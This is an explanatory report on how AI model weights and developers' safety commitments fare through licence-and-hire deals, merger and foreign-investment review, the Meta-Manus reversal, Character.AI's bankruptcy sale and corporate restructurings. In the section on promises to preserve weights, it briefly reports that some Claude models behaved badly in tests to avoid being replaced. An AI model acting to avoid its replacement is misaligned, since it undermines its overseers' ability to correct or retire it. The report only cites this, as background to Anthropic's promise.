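| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Non-exclusive | Two of three founders, almost all staff | Kept its models and its chatbot, Pi; turned to business customers |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | About $330 million | Non-exclusive | Co-founders and much of the team | Kept its models; gave up building general ones |
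| Amazon and Covariant, August 2024 | About $400 million | Non-exclusive | Three founders, about a quarter of staff | Kept its robotics models and warehouse customers |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Non-exclusive | Both founders, about 30 of 130 staff | Kept its chatbot service; relied more on other developers' models |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive | Two founders, about 40 researchers | Another start-up, Cognition, bought it within days |
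| Nvidia and Poolside, August 2026 | $6 billion, plus $1 billion for a stake | Non-exclusive | Offers to 109 staff; founders stay | Keeps its software and its Laguna models |
| Amazon and Decart, November 2026 | About $7.5 billion | Purchase of software | Founders and research team | Keeps its own AI models |

Google made its deal with Windsurf, which made a coding assistant, after OpenAI's $3 billion purchase of the company collapsed. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI was reportedly one obstacle to that purchase, because it could have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology too.

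Nvidia's licence from Poolside covers the software Poolside used to build its models, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*. Poolside told its investors that the deal was neither an acquisition nor an acqui-hire (buying a company to get its staff). In a hybrid deal, Amazon is buying Decart's software for making AI models run more cheaply, but not Decart's own models, which generate virtual environments, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B*. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) describes a similar proposed deal.

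In both 2026 deals in the table, the buyer wanted the means of making or running models more than any finished model. A good team and its tools can keep producing new weights as old ones go out of date, which happens within months.

### Weights without the people who trained them

A start-up that loses its researchers can keep running its model, but keeping it safe is harder. When users get around the safeguards, someone has to reproduce the problem, write new training examples, fine-tune the model and check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The researchers who trained the model know which data caused earlier failures and which tests it barely passed. Much of that may never have been written down, and nobody can read it from the weights.

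The CMA similarly found that intellectual property in this field is unlikely to stay competitive unless an expert team keeps developing the product. Microsoft had to lend engineers back to Inflection because Inflection's new employees needed their predecessors' help. Groq, a chip designer, kept its technology when Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired Groq's top engineers in December 2025. Dina reports that investors valued what remained at $3.5 billion the following August, about half of Groq's value before the deal.

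The later histories of the companies in the table partly support this worry. Inflection's new chief executive said in late 2024 that the company was no longer competing to build the next generation of models. Adept said it would rely on the models it already had, and Character.AI turned to models that others had trained. Covariant lost its founders but kept most of its staff. Windsurf's remaining staff were without their research leaders for only a few days before Cognition bought the company.

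However, losing the ability to train leading models doesn't necessarily make a company's existing model unsafe. There is no clear public evidence that the departures caused a serious safety failure at any of these companies, though outsiders might not know if a company skipped a safety test.

Character.AI is the hardest case to fit to the theory, because the staff who understand a model best aren't always the most cautious about it. A 14-year-old user in Florida died by suicide in February 2024, six months before Google's deal. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google, blaming the chatbot, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The founders had reportedly left Google in 2021 after it declined to release their earlier chatbot, partly over safety concerns. After they returned to Google, the remaining company introduced a separate model for teenagers, and in November 2025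 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. The company was under heavy legal and public pressure by then, but it made both changes without the people who had designed the service.

The 2026 deals could be a harder test. Decart will have several models but neither its founders nor its research team. At Poolside, the 109 people with offers from Nvidia worked on Laguna, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software*. Laguna's weights are public, so outside researchers can at least study it and fix their own copies, but nobody outside Decart can do this with any model it keeps closed.

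The parties could reduce this risk in the contract. Transition support like Inflection's could explicitly cover safety work, and the departing staff could hand over their tests, training records and a list of known weaknesses. The start-up could also agree to withdraw the model if it still couldn't maintain it. The buyer has little commercial reason to ask for any of this, because it isn't buying the service and probably won't be blamed when the service fails.

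### The case for these deals

Many start-ups agree to these deals because they can't afford to keep training. Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* reports that Poolside had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 chips, missed the deadline and lost the cluster. Poolside now plans to pass Nvidia's $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027. Inflection's investors reportedly got back a little more than they had put in. If investors expected to lose everything whenever a developer fell behind, fewer of them would fund competitors to the largest companies. A developer without a deal might also go bankrupt, and its weights could then be sold to the highest bidder.

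A deal of this kind may also keep a product running that an outright purchase would have ended. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no interest in a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark, so it would have had little reason to keep Pi running if it had bought Inflection. Under the actual deal, Inflection kept Pi available, though it later limited how many messages free users could send.

The company left behind may not survive, though. Warren and colleagues describe the case of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale for more than $14 billion and hired its chief executive. Google, Scale's largest customer, then cut ties because it saw Scale as part of a competitor. Within weeks, Scale dismissed 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors.

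Large companies can usually afford more security specialists and testing than start-ups, which is a better argument for buying a start-up outright than for a licence-and-hire deal. After a licence-and-hire deal, the large company protects only its own copy of the weights, and the start-up still has the original, with less money or fewer engineers to guard it. A thief needs only one copy and will probably choose the easier target. The deal would improve security only if the start-up moved its copy to the large company's systems or deleted it.

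### Merger control

In the US, companies must notify the antitrust authorities before most acquisitions worth more than $133.9 million, so that officials can challenge a merger before it happens. Every deal in the table was larger than that, but the duty applies only to acquisitions of "assets or stock" (Mintz, 2026). Officials have long treated an exclusive licence as an asset, because it takes the technology away from its owner, but they don't treat a non-exclusive licence as one. Hiring people doesn't normally count either. This gives buyers a reason to accept a non-exclusive licence even when they are paying billions. It also explains why the start-up usually keeps a model it can no longer develop.

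The Federal Trade Commission's top antitrust official said these deals appear designed solely to avoid the reporting rules (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). Warren and colleagues point to a federal regulation under which the authorities must already ignore any device used to avoid notification and look at the substance of the transaction. The authorities can also investigate unreported deals, as Commissioner Mark Meador says in Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) advises companies to consider documenting why they decided not to report a deal.

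The American Action Forum, a think tank, has challenged the claim that large technology companies buy start-ups to stop them becoming rivals. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson thinks the previous administration's tough stance on mergers encouraged companies to look for alternatives, according to PYMNTS. He told MLex (2026) in June that the agency had become better at spotting licence-and-hire deals before they close and was studying whether its powers were sufficient. The FTC and the Justice Department have looked into the Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals, but as of December 2026 neither appears to have blocked or reversed a licence-and-hire deal.

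British law gave the CMA an easier route because it covers "enterprises", meaning business activities, whatever the legal form of the deal. Microsoft argued that it had only hired individuals who chose to resign, and that Inflection still owned its products and controlled their future. The CMA replied that Microsoft had gained more than it could have by recruiting on the open market, because it got a working team with shared projects and methods, and the rights to continue them. A team and its know-how could be an enterprise even without the licence.

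The CMA decided that the deal was a merger but cleared it. Microsoft and OpenAI together had 60–70% of British visits to the chatbot websites it compared, and Inflection added less than five percentage points. Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger, but could not intervene because Inflection did too little business in Germany. The European Commission had to drop its review after an EU court ruling limited which cases national authorities could refer to it. The Commission now encourages member states to refer such deals when they can, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026).

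Merger control protects competition, so clearance does not show whether the new holder will secure a model or test it properly. Protecting competition can even conflict with security. A regulator might welcome a non-exclusive licence because it preserves two competitors, even though both would then hold copies of the model that need protecting.

### Foreign buyers and the Manus order

Governments use a separate process, foreign-investment review, to decide whether a foreign buyer would endanger national security. In the US, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) conducts these reviews. A 2018 law extended them to some minority investments in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data (Zhou, 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). CFIUS can clear a deal, attach conditions or have it stopped. But it doesn't review an American company's purchase of an American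 developer, even if the buyer protects its models poorly.

A licence that gives a foreign company no shares and no say in the business generally falls outside CFIUS review, so whether it is allowed depends on export controls. The British government can block a licence even when nobody is buying a business, as it did in 2022 when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing computer-vision technology to a company in Beijing.

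China went further still in its review of Manus, reversing a completed purchase of a company based abroad. Manus is an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until it moved the business to Singapore in summer 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought the company on 29 December for more than $2 billion.

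China's commerce ministry announced an assessment ten days later, according to Digital Policy Alert. On 27 April 2026, the country's main planning agency prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* reports that the agency's one-line statement didn't name Meta.

The order gave no detailed reasons. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, suggests that officials objected to the transfer of technology developed largely in China, the movement of data and skilled staff abroad, and an apparent attempt to escape Chinese rules by relocating. Chinese regulators look at where a company's technology and people come from, so moving its headquarters doesn't necessarily put it beyond their reach. They also count material influence over a company's technology as control.

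China could enforce the order partly because it had power over the people involved. Manus executives reportedly faced restrictions on leaving the country during the review (The Online Citizen, *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry*, 2026). Meta's headquarters in the United States and Manus's in Singapore would not have protected founders who were still in China.

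By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again and would delete data generated by certain users since Meta bought it. Manus attributed this to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). The founders were back in charge by September. Manus's ownership was still unsettled, and the Chinese technology company Tencent was in talks that could make it the largest shareholder (China Money Network, *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal*, 2026).

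Meta could return the shares and close its connections to Manus's systems, but its engineers would still know what they had learned. The companies had four months before the ban, and Meta had described the two teams as already "deeply integrated", according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Neither company appears to have said whether Meta deleted any copies it had made of Manus's code or models, and Chinese officials would have found this very hard to check.

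A review before the sale would avoid this problem, and China's rules require one for sensitive deals that give a foreign investor control. But a full review can take 105 working days, or about five months, even without an extension. By then free models might have caught up, and the developer could have lost much of the lead that made it worth buying.

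## What happens to models in bankruptcy

A developer running out of money can't wait five months for a regulator to approve its sale. US bankruptcy law lets it sell its models within weeks, under a judge whose main concern is getting creditors a fair price. Character.AI, which licensed its technology to Google in 2024 and lost its founders in the deal, began selling its models this way in October 2026.

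### From filing to sale

A failing company that wants to keep operating usually files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which normally leaves its managers in charge. Everything it owns, including any title to its weights, goes into an "estate" for the benefit of creditors. The filing starts an automatic stay, which bars creditors from suing the company or seizing its property. A cloud host that then deleted the weights over an old unpaid bill would probably violate the stay, although it doesn't have to keep supplying machines without payment. Regulators can still enforce consumer protection law, so the FTC could continue to seek a deletion order.

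Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell its assets before creditors vote on a plan for its debts. The company first looks for a "stalking horse", a bidder whose signed offer sets the minimum price. This bidder usually gets a break-up fee if someone else wins. The judge approves the bidding rules, rivals submit offers by a deadline, and the company holds an auction. At a final hearing, the judge decides whether the company has a sound business reason for the sale, has told the right people about it and has found a buyer acting in good faith. Section 363 doesn't require the judge to consider whether the buyer can keep model weights secure.

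The buyer in a bankruptcy sale normally takes the assets "free and clear" of earlier claims, which attach to the sale proceeds instead. A free and clear sale needs a legal ground, such as the claimant's consent or a price higher than all the debts secured on the asset. If an author has sued over a model's training data, the claim for past damages stays with the estate. But the buyer is still responsible for its own conduct, so if the weights contain an illegal copy of a book, duplicating them may infringe the copyright again.

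Managers can't simply publish or delete the weights during the case, because creditors have a claim to what the weights would sell for. If the company files under Chapter 7 instead, a trustee takes over, usually closes the business and sells what is left. Trustees can abandon property that isn't worth selling. But in *Midlantic v. New Jersey* (1986), a case about contaminated oil, the Supreme Court held that a trustee can't abandon property in violation of a law that protects the public from an identified hazard. That rule could one day apply to a model that helps people make pathogens, but only if a law treated its weights as such a hazard.

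### Lenders with security over the weights

A lender can take security over a developer's intellectual property, which gives it first claim on the money from selling that property. It has to register this claim publicly. For most intangible assets, it files a notice in the state where the borrower is incorporated, but courts have required a filing at the US Copyright Office for registered copyrights. It is unsettled whether copyright covers weights, so a careful lender would file in both places. If the lender doesn't register its claim properly, the bankrupt company can usually have it set aside, and the lender ranks with the ordinary creditors.

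Suppose a developer owes a bank $30 million, secured on all its intellectual property, and owes $20 million to its cloud host and other suppliers. If the weights and code sell for $20 million, the bank gets that money, minus some costs of the sale, and the suppliers get none of it. The bank could also bid the debt it is owed instead of cash, offering up to the full $30 million without paying anything. A rival might then have to pay more than $30 million for assets worth $20 million to anyone else, so a bank with no AI staff could end up owning the model.

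After secured lenders are paid, any remaining money goes to the costs of the bankruptcy case, then to certain wages and taxes, then to ordinary creditors, and finally to shareholders. A sponsor or data supplier whose only claim is for breach of contract is usually an ordinary creditor and may get a few cents on the dollar.

The seller has to satisfy the judge and usually its secured lenders. It also has to deal with the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, and with a committee of ordinary creditors if there is one. If the buyer wants to take over contracts, the seller must first pay any arrears on them.

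### What protects existing licensees

A bankrupt company can "reject" contracts it no longer wants to perform. In 1985 a federal appeals court held in *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* that a licensee lost its right to use a metal-coating process when the bankrupt licensor rejected the licence. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n), which lets a licensee of intellectual property keep its rights, including any exclusivity, for the rest of the licence if it keeps paying royalties. The licensee can also demand a copy of the technology if its contract provides for one. However, it keeps only the rights it had when the company filed for bankruptcy, and the company no longer has to supply updates or support, such as new versions of a model or fixes when users find a way around its safeguards.

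The Bankruptcy Code defines intellectual property as trade secrets, patented inventions and patent applications, plant varieties, works protected by US copyright, and the layouts of computer chips. Weights fit this list only as trade secrets or, more doubtfully, as copyrighted works. Section 365(n) should therefore protect a licensee of a closed model's secret weights. If the weights have leaked widely, they may no longer be a trade secret, and the licensee could lose that protection even if it had nothing to do with the leak.

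A licensee that already has its own copy would be less affected by this. If the law recognises no property in the weights, a later owner has little basis for stopping the licensee from using them. The Supreme Court also held in *Mission Product v. Tempnology* (2019), a trademark case, that rejecting a contract is a breach and doesn't cancel rights already granted. A licensee without a copy is at greater risk, because it may need section 365(n) to get one. It can avoid the problem by getting a copy at the start, as the sponsor in the first example should have done, or by having an independent agent hold one for it. Customers who only pay for access over the internet usually have no licence to the weights. If the company rejects their contract, the service stops and they have a claim for money.

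Courts disagree about whether a free-and-clear sale can end a licensee's rights. In *Precision Industries v. Qualitech* (2003), an appeals court held that a tenant that didn't object to a sale had lost its lease, although section 365 also protects tenants. A New Jersey bankruptcy judge ruled in 2014 that licensees who hadn't consented kept their rights. A licensee should therefore object before the hearing, even if it thinks section 365(n) covers it.

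### Character.AI's sales

Character.AI spent more than a year looking for a buyer before it went bankrupt. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) cites a court declaration in which the company's banker said an earlier bank had approached about 28 parties and received one proposal, which the company couldn't use. The others were impressed by the product but put off by lawsuits and regulators.

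Disney then hired 66 of the company's 86 employees, including its chief executive, and paid $7.5 million in advance for a licence. The staff's pay and retention bonuses will cost about $180 million over three years, according to court papers described in Rijo's *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company* (2026). That money goes directly to the employees, so creditors can't claim any of it.

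Character.ai filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8–9 million a month. At that rate, it would lose another $21–24 million by the end of December, when it hoped to complete its sales. Losses on this scale help explain why bankruptcy sales move so quickly.

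Disney made the first bid, offering $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. The licence covers nine patents and the code for training the chatbots, keeping them safe and serving them to users. It doesn't cover the finished models, which stayed in the estate with the app and the users' chats.

Many states objected to the auction rules, which required a rival to bid at least $21.7 million and gave Disney a $700,000 fee if it lost. *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney* (Rijo, 2026) reports their argument that bids as low as $15.2 million would have left the estate better off. States also complained that Disney would keep the staff even if it lost, according to *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say* (Rijo, 2026). A rival that won the code would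 still lack most of the people who knew how it worked. Judge Brendan Shannon indicated on 30 October that he would overrule the objections, and the rules took effect on 4 November.

On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as first bidder for the platform and models. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer secret because disclosure might reveal the backer's investment strategy. The judge approved the opening bid only on condition that Character.AI name the backer. Harrison Dupré (2026) identifies it in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

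The auction took place on 1 December. The company announced the results the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026):

| | Disney | Smirks and Pangs |
|---|---|---|
| Opening bid | $20 million | $10 million in cash, plus liabilities |
| Winning bid | $20 million | Over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash |
| What it gets | Licence to some code and patents, and certain legal claims | App, brand, AI models, server contracts and user accounts |
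| Fee if outbid | $700,000 | $350,000 |

The company also named Immersive Holdings as the backup bidder for the platform in case the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through. The auction worked well for creditors, raising the cash price for the platform and models to almost two and a half times the opening bid. But Disney expected to spend about seven times as much on the staff as Smirks and Pangs would pay in cash for the models and everything sold with them.

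Neither sale is final. The judge is due to hear them on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both around 31 December.

### The attorneys general and the users' chats

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the judge to reject the platform sale on its proposed terms. They said the sale would transfer chats from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Hong quotes them as arguing that state law bars the company from selling personal information, particularly chats that are sensitive or that users wrote as minors. They also argued that the platform can't be sold without the safeguards required by state consumer protection and companion chatbot laws.

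*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Character.AI's promises to the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, about user consent, age checks and minors would expire when the sale closed. The buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that date. The contract also required a court order that protected the buyer from claims over earlier chats and imposed no duties the buyer hadn't accepted.

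Under bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy forbids passing on customers' personal information can sell that information only in line with the policy or after an independent ombudsman has advised the court. In the second case, the judge must also consider whether anyone has shown that the sale would break other laws. Character.AI argued that its policy allowed the transfer. According to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), the US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that the chatbot itself told users it wouldn't share their conversations without permission.

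*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the judge at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman. The US Trustee appointed one, Lucy Thomson, on 18 November. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that, according to North Carolina's attorney general, the ombudsman must report before any assets are transferred. No report from Thomson appears to be public yet.

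Character.AI replied that this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said that Smirks and Pangs would keep running the platform, and that existing users needed their accounts and chat histories to continue using it. It also said that no under-18 users' accounts or associated data would transfer.

That exclusion would meet an important part of the states' demands, but it may not cover old chats from users who have since turned 18. Someone who used the app at 15 in 2023 could be an adult by now, and the company's notice doesn't mention these chats. The company also said that the buyer was committed to high safety and privacy standards. The judge could protect users better by writing that commitment into the sale order, because a press notice is much harder to enforce.

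Objections to a bankruptcy sale can improve its terms. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, more than two dozen states challenged the sale of its customers' DNA data. The winning bidder, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, promised to honour the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data.

### The objection to the models

In a 20 November filing, the states also asked the judge to exclude from the sale certain sensitive data and any models trained on it, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). They cited the FTC's settlements with Everalbum and WW International, which required the companies to delete models as well as data. According to Bot Mutiny, the ombudsman's task also includes reviewing any sale of AI-related assets.

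Character.AI says it trains its models on users' interactions, so leaving minors' accounts out of the sale doesn't remove what the models learned from them. The company's notice lists AI models among the assets that Smirks and Pangs will get and mentions no exception for models trained on minors' chats. It may still be possible to separate those models. According to Jones, the company told its buyer that it had records of the source of each model's transferred training data and the consents that applied.

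Jones wants the court to pause the sale until someone has examined those records. That seems reasonable if a review would take a week or two, but the company could run out of operating money during a long delay.

The states' legal argument is harder to make for the models than for the chats. The privacy rule in bankruptcy protects personally identifiable information, such as names and contact details. It would clearly cover many chats, but would probably cover weights only if someone could extract such details from them. The FTC settlements don't depend on extraction, but the companies in those cases agreed to delete their own models. By ordering deletion, Judge Shannon would take a valuable asset from creditors, many of whom had no part in collecting the data. He could more easily let the buyer take the models on condition that it tests them for memorised chats and retrains any that fail.

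### Why a frontier model would be harder

The Character.AI case tests the bankruptcy procedure, but not how it would work for a dangerous model. The company's models weren't frontier models, and apparently no one in the case has argued that the weights could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. The dispute is about users' privacy and children's safety, and state attorneys general already have laws and staff to deal with both.

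The same procedure could be much riskier with a frontier model. Smirks and Pangs won the auction 18 days after being formed. The judge made Character.AI name the backer under his general discretion, not a rule about AI, so another judge might accept a confidential backer if the price was high enough. CFIUS could review the sale only if the buyer was foreign. A government agency could still object in court, as the states did here, if it learned of the sale in time and had a law to rely on.

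### Builder.ai's faster collapse

Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI-assisted app development, had much less time than Character.AI, which was able to hold an auction. Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund had backed Builder.ai, and investors had valued it at more than $1 billion. In 2025, after the company sharply reduced its reported revenue, a lender took $37 million from its bank accounts, leaving about $5 million. The company announced in May that it was insolvent, and its American arm filed for Chapter 7 liquidation soon afterwards.

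The lender used its rights over Builder.ai's cash, so it didn't have to take the software or sell it. Builder.ai reportedly owed Amazon about $85 million and Microsoft about $30 million, much of it for cloud services. The debts alone wouldn't have given either company a right to use Builder.ai's software, but a customer that owes its cloud host that much risks losing online access to its files.

Builder.ai is a weak precedent for what happens to valuable weights in bankruptcy, because it depended heavily on human programmers. It isn't publicly clear what happened to any models it had trained. But a lender could also empty the accounts of a developer with better models. The developer might then be unable to pay the engineers who guard the weights, even though the weights are worth far more than the loan.

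### Promises to preserve weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of models it used significantly inside the company from then on. One reason was that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests to avoid being replaced, and a promise not to delete them might reduce that risk. Anthropic also said that some users value particular models, that researchers can learn from old ones, and that models might have interests that matter morally.

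The promise lasts for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It would cover a model that Anthropic retired for commercial reasons, but it could end just as a bankruptcy put the weights at risk. In January 2026, Anthropic added to the document that sets out Claude's intended character and values that it would try to preserve the weights beyond the company's lifetime, except in extreme cases such as a legal requirement to delete them. OpenAI and Google don't appear to have made a comparable public promise about their weights if they close.

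A bankruptcy judge probably wouldn't have to enforce Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights. The promise is a public statement of policy, so it gives no particular creditor or user an obvious right to have the weights kept. The weights would belong to the estate, and a buyer might pay more if the seller deleted every other copy to keep the model exclusive. The buyer could also delete the model later.

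Storing a model's weights would cost little. At about a dollar per terabyte a month, a typical price for archive storage, a file the size of Kimi K3 costs less than $20 a year to keep. Protecting a frontier model from thieves costs far more, and someone also has to decide who may run it. Anthropic hasn't publicly named anyone who would do either job if it closed, so a preserved copy could be left with no one responsible for guarding it.

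## Whether safety commitments bind the next holder

A developer's safety commitments, meaning its promises about testing, securing, preserving, releasing or restricting its models, can lapse when a model changes hands. Anthropic's promise to preserve its model weights, for example, might not outlast the company. Whether the next holder has to keep a commitment depends mostly on what made it binding on the first holder.

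### What makes a promise binding

Many commitments are voluntary policies that a developer publishes on its website. Outsiders usually can't sue just because the developer breaks one. A regulator can act if the policy misled consumers, and investors can sue if it misled them when they bought shares. But these claims concern the misleading statement, so they wouldn't normally make the company run a test it had skipped. A policy stays with the company, which can change it whenever it likes.

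If a developer makes a safety commitment in a contract, the other party can sue for damages if the developer breaks it, and can sometimes get a court order to enforce it. Someone who buys only the weights isn't bound unless they take over the contract. Some promises about land, such as a ban on building on it, automatically bind later owners. US courts have mostly refused to extend that rule to movable goods, so a developer can't count on it for weights.

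A company's charter, the document that sets out its purpose and powers, binds its directors. Several AI developers are public benefit corporations, whose directors have to balance profit against a stated public benefit. In Delaware only shareholders can sue over that balance, and together they need to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. According to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, legal scholars can't find a case in which anyone has enforced such a company's mission in court. A charter doesn't bind the next holder of the weights, and a new owner of the company with enough votes can amend it.

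A charitable purpose is harder to abandon, because a charity's directors can't simply vote to spend its assets on something else. In California, the attorney general, the charity itself and its directors and officers can sue to enforce the purpose, but donors generally can't unless they kept a contractual or property interest in the gift. Someone who receives charitable property for nothing, or buys it knowing that the sale is a breach, may also have to hold it for the original purpose, though a buyer who pays a fair price in good faith doesn't. No court appears to have applied this rule to model weights.

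A statute applies to anyone who fits its definition, regardless of what they have promised, and usually only a public authority can enforce it. A statute can also turn a voluntary policy into a legal duty. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer writes the framework and can change it. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

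### One promise through five changes

Suppose a developer has published a policy not to release any model until an outside laboratory has tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer has finished training a new model but hasn't yet had it tested.

| What happens next | Does the promise still apply? | What would carry it over |
|---|---|---|
| The developer licenses the weights to a cloud company | To the developer, but not to the licensee | A licence term requiring the test before the licensee's first release |
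| The research team leaves for a rival | To the developer, but not to any model the team trains at the rival | The rival's own policy, or a statute |
| A larger company buys the developer's shares | Yes, until the new owner changes the policy | A charter term that the owner can't change without an outsider's consent |
| A buyer takes only the weights | No | A term in the sale contract, with someone able to enforce it |
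| The government orders early delivery | Not to that delivery, if the order is valid | A testing requirement in the order |

In the first case, the developer could technically keep its promise while the licensee released the untested model to the public. It could argue that giving the weights to one business partner isn't a "release". A policy should therefore specify whether it covers private transfers. Microsoft's early tests of GPT-4 in India suggest that even a shared review process may not be enough.

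When the researchers leave, the developer's promise still stands, but the developer may have lost the people who could prepare the model for testing and fix any problems the laboratory found.

After a share purchase, the new owner can replace the directors and delete the testing rule the same week, even though this looks like the safest change because the company and its policy stay the same. To prevent this, the developer could give an independent foundation a special share before the sale, with a veto over changes to the rule. A buyer would probably pay less for a company with such a restriction, which may be why founders seldom insist on one.

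After a sale of the weights, even a good contract term may go unenforced. If the seller is paid and then closes, nobody is left with both the right and a reason to sue. The parties could solve this by giving the testing laboratory its own right to enforce the term.

In the last case, the government might use the Defense Production Act to demand the model before the test. A funder whose contract required the test might recover nothing, because the Act protects companies from liability when they comply. A developer can still refuse an ordinary government contract, as Anthropic did, but it may lose much more than that one customer.

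### DeepMind's ethics board and military exclusion

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in January 2014. As part of the deal, DeepMind's founders demanded that Google set up an ethics board and that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. The Economist reported in 2019 that the two sides had also signed an agreement giving the ethics board control over any artificial general intelligence the laboratory created.

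The board reportedly met once, in 2015, and Google never published a list of its members. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. The merged teams built the Gemini models together, which made it hard to say which technology the 2014 promise covered.

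The military exclusion gave way more slowly. In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract, Google adopted company-wide principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms. These principles were narrower than a ban on all military use. Time magazine reported in August 2024 that about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025, and that December the Pentagon put Gemini on its new AI platform for staff.

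Google's ownership explains why DeepMind's leaders couldn't stop the policy change, but it doesn't fully explain why the policy changed. An independent DeepMind might well have done the same. In the eleven years since the acquisition, the technology had become far more useful to armies. Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind founder who still ran the laboratory, co-wrote the post announcing the new principles and argued that democracies should lead in AI. OpenAI, which no company had acquired, dropped its own ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024.

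The agreement also lacked an outside enforcer. Only the founders and perhaps the other sellers had an obvious right to sue Google, and the founders worked for Google. Neither side has published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke it, renegotiated it or found that its terms no longer applied.

### xAI's legal form and safety policy

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation with the stated aim of having a positive effect on society and the environment. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its progress each year and to publish a report.

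TipRanks' *Elon Musk's xAI secretly changed its public benefit corporation status*, citing CNBC, reports that xAI had given up this status by 9 May 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* notes that Musk was then in a legal dispute with OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its public mission.

xAI's public-benefit duty ended ten months before the first of its two mergers, so the mergers can't have caused its loss. xAI bought Musk's social network X in March 2025 in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion, according to Fortune (2026), and the combined company didn't restore the benefit status. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk confirms SpaceX has acquired xAI* (2026) reports that Nevada's records list SpaceX as xAI's "managing member", the usual term for an owner that runs a limited liability company.

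xAI's safety policy is less clear-cut. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. xAI produced a draft on time, but it covered only future models that the company hadn't yet begun to develop. xAI said it would finish a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, which fell about six weeks after the purchase of X, and published the framework in August 2025. Combining two companies may have delayed the work. xAI may also have given it a low priority all along, as the thin first draft suggests.

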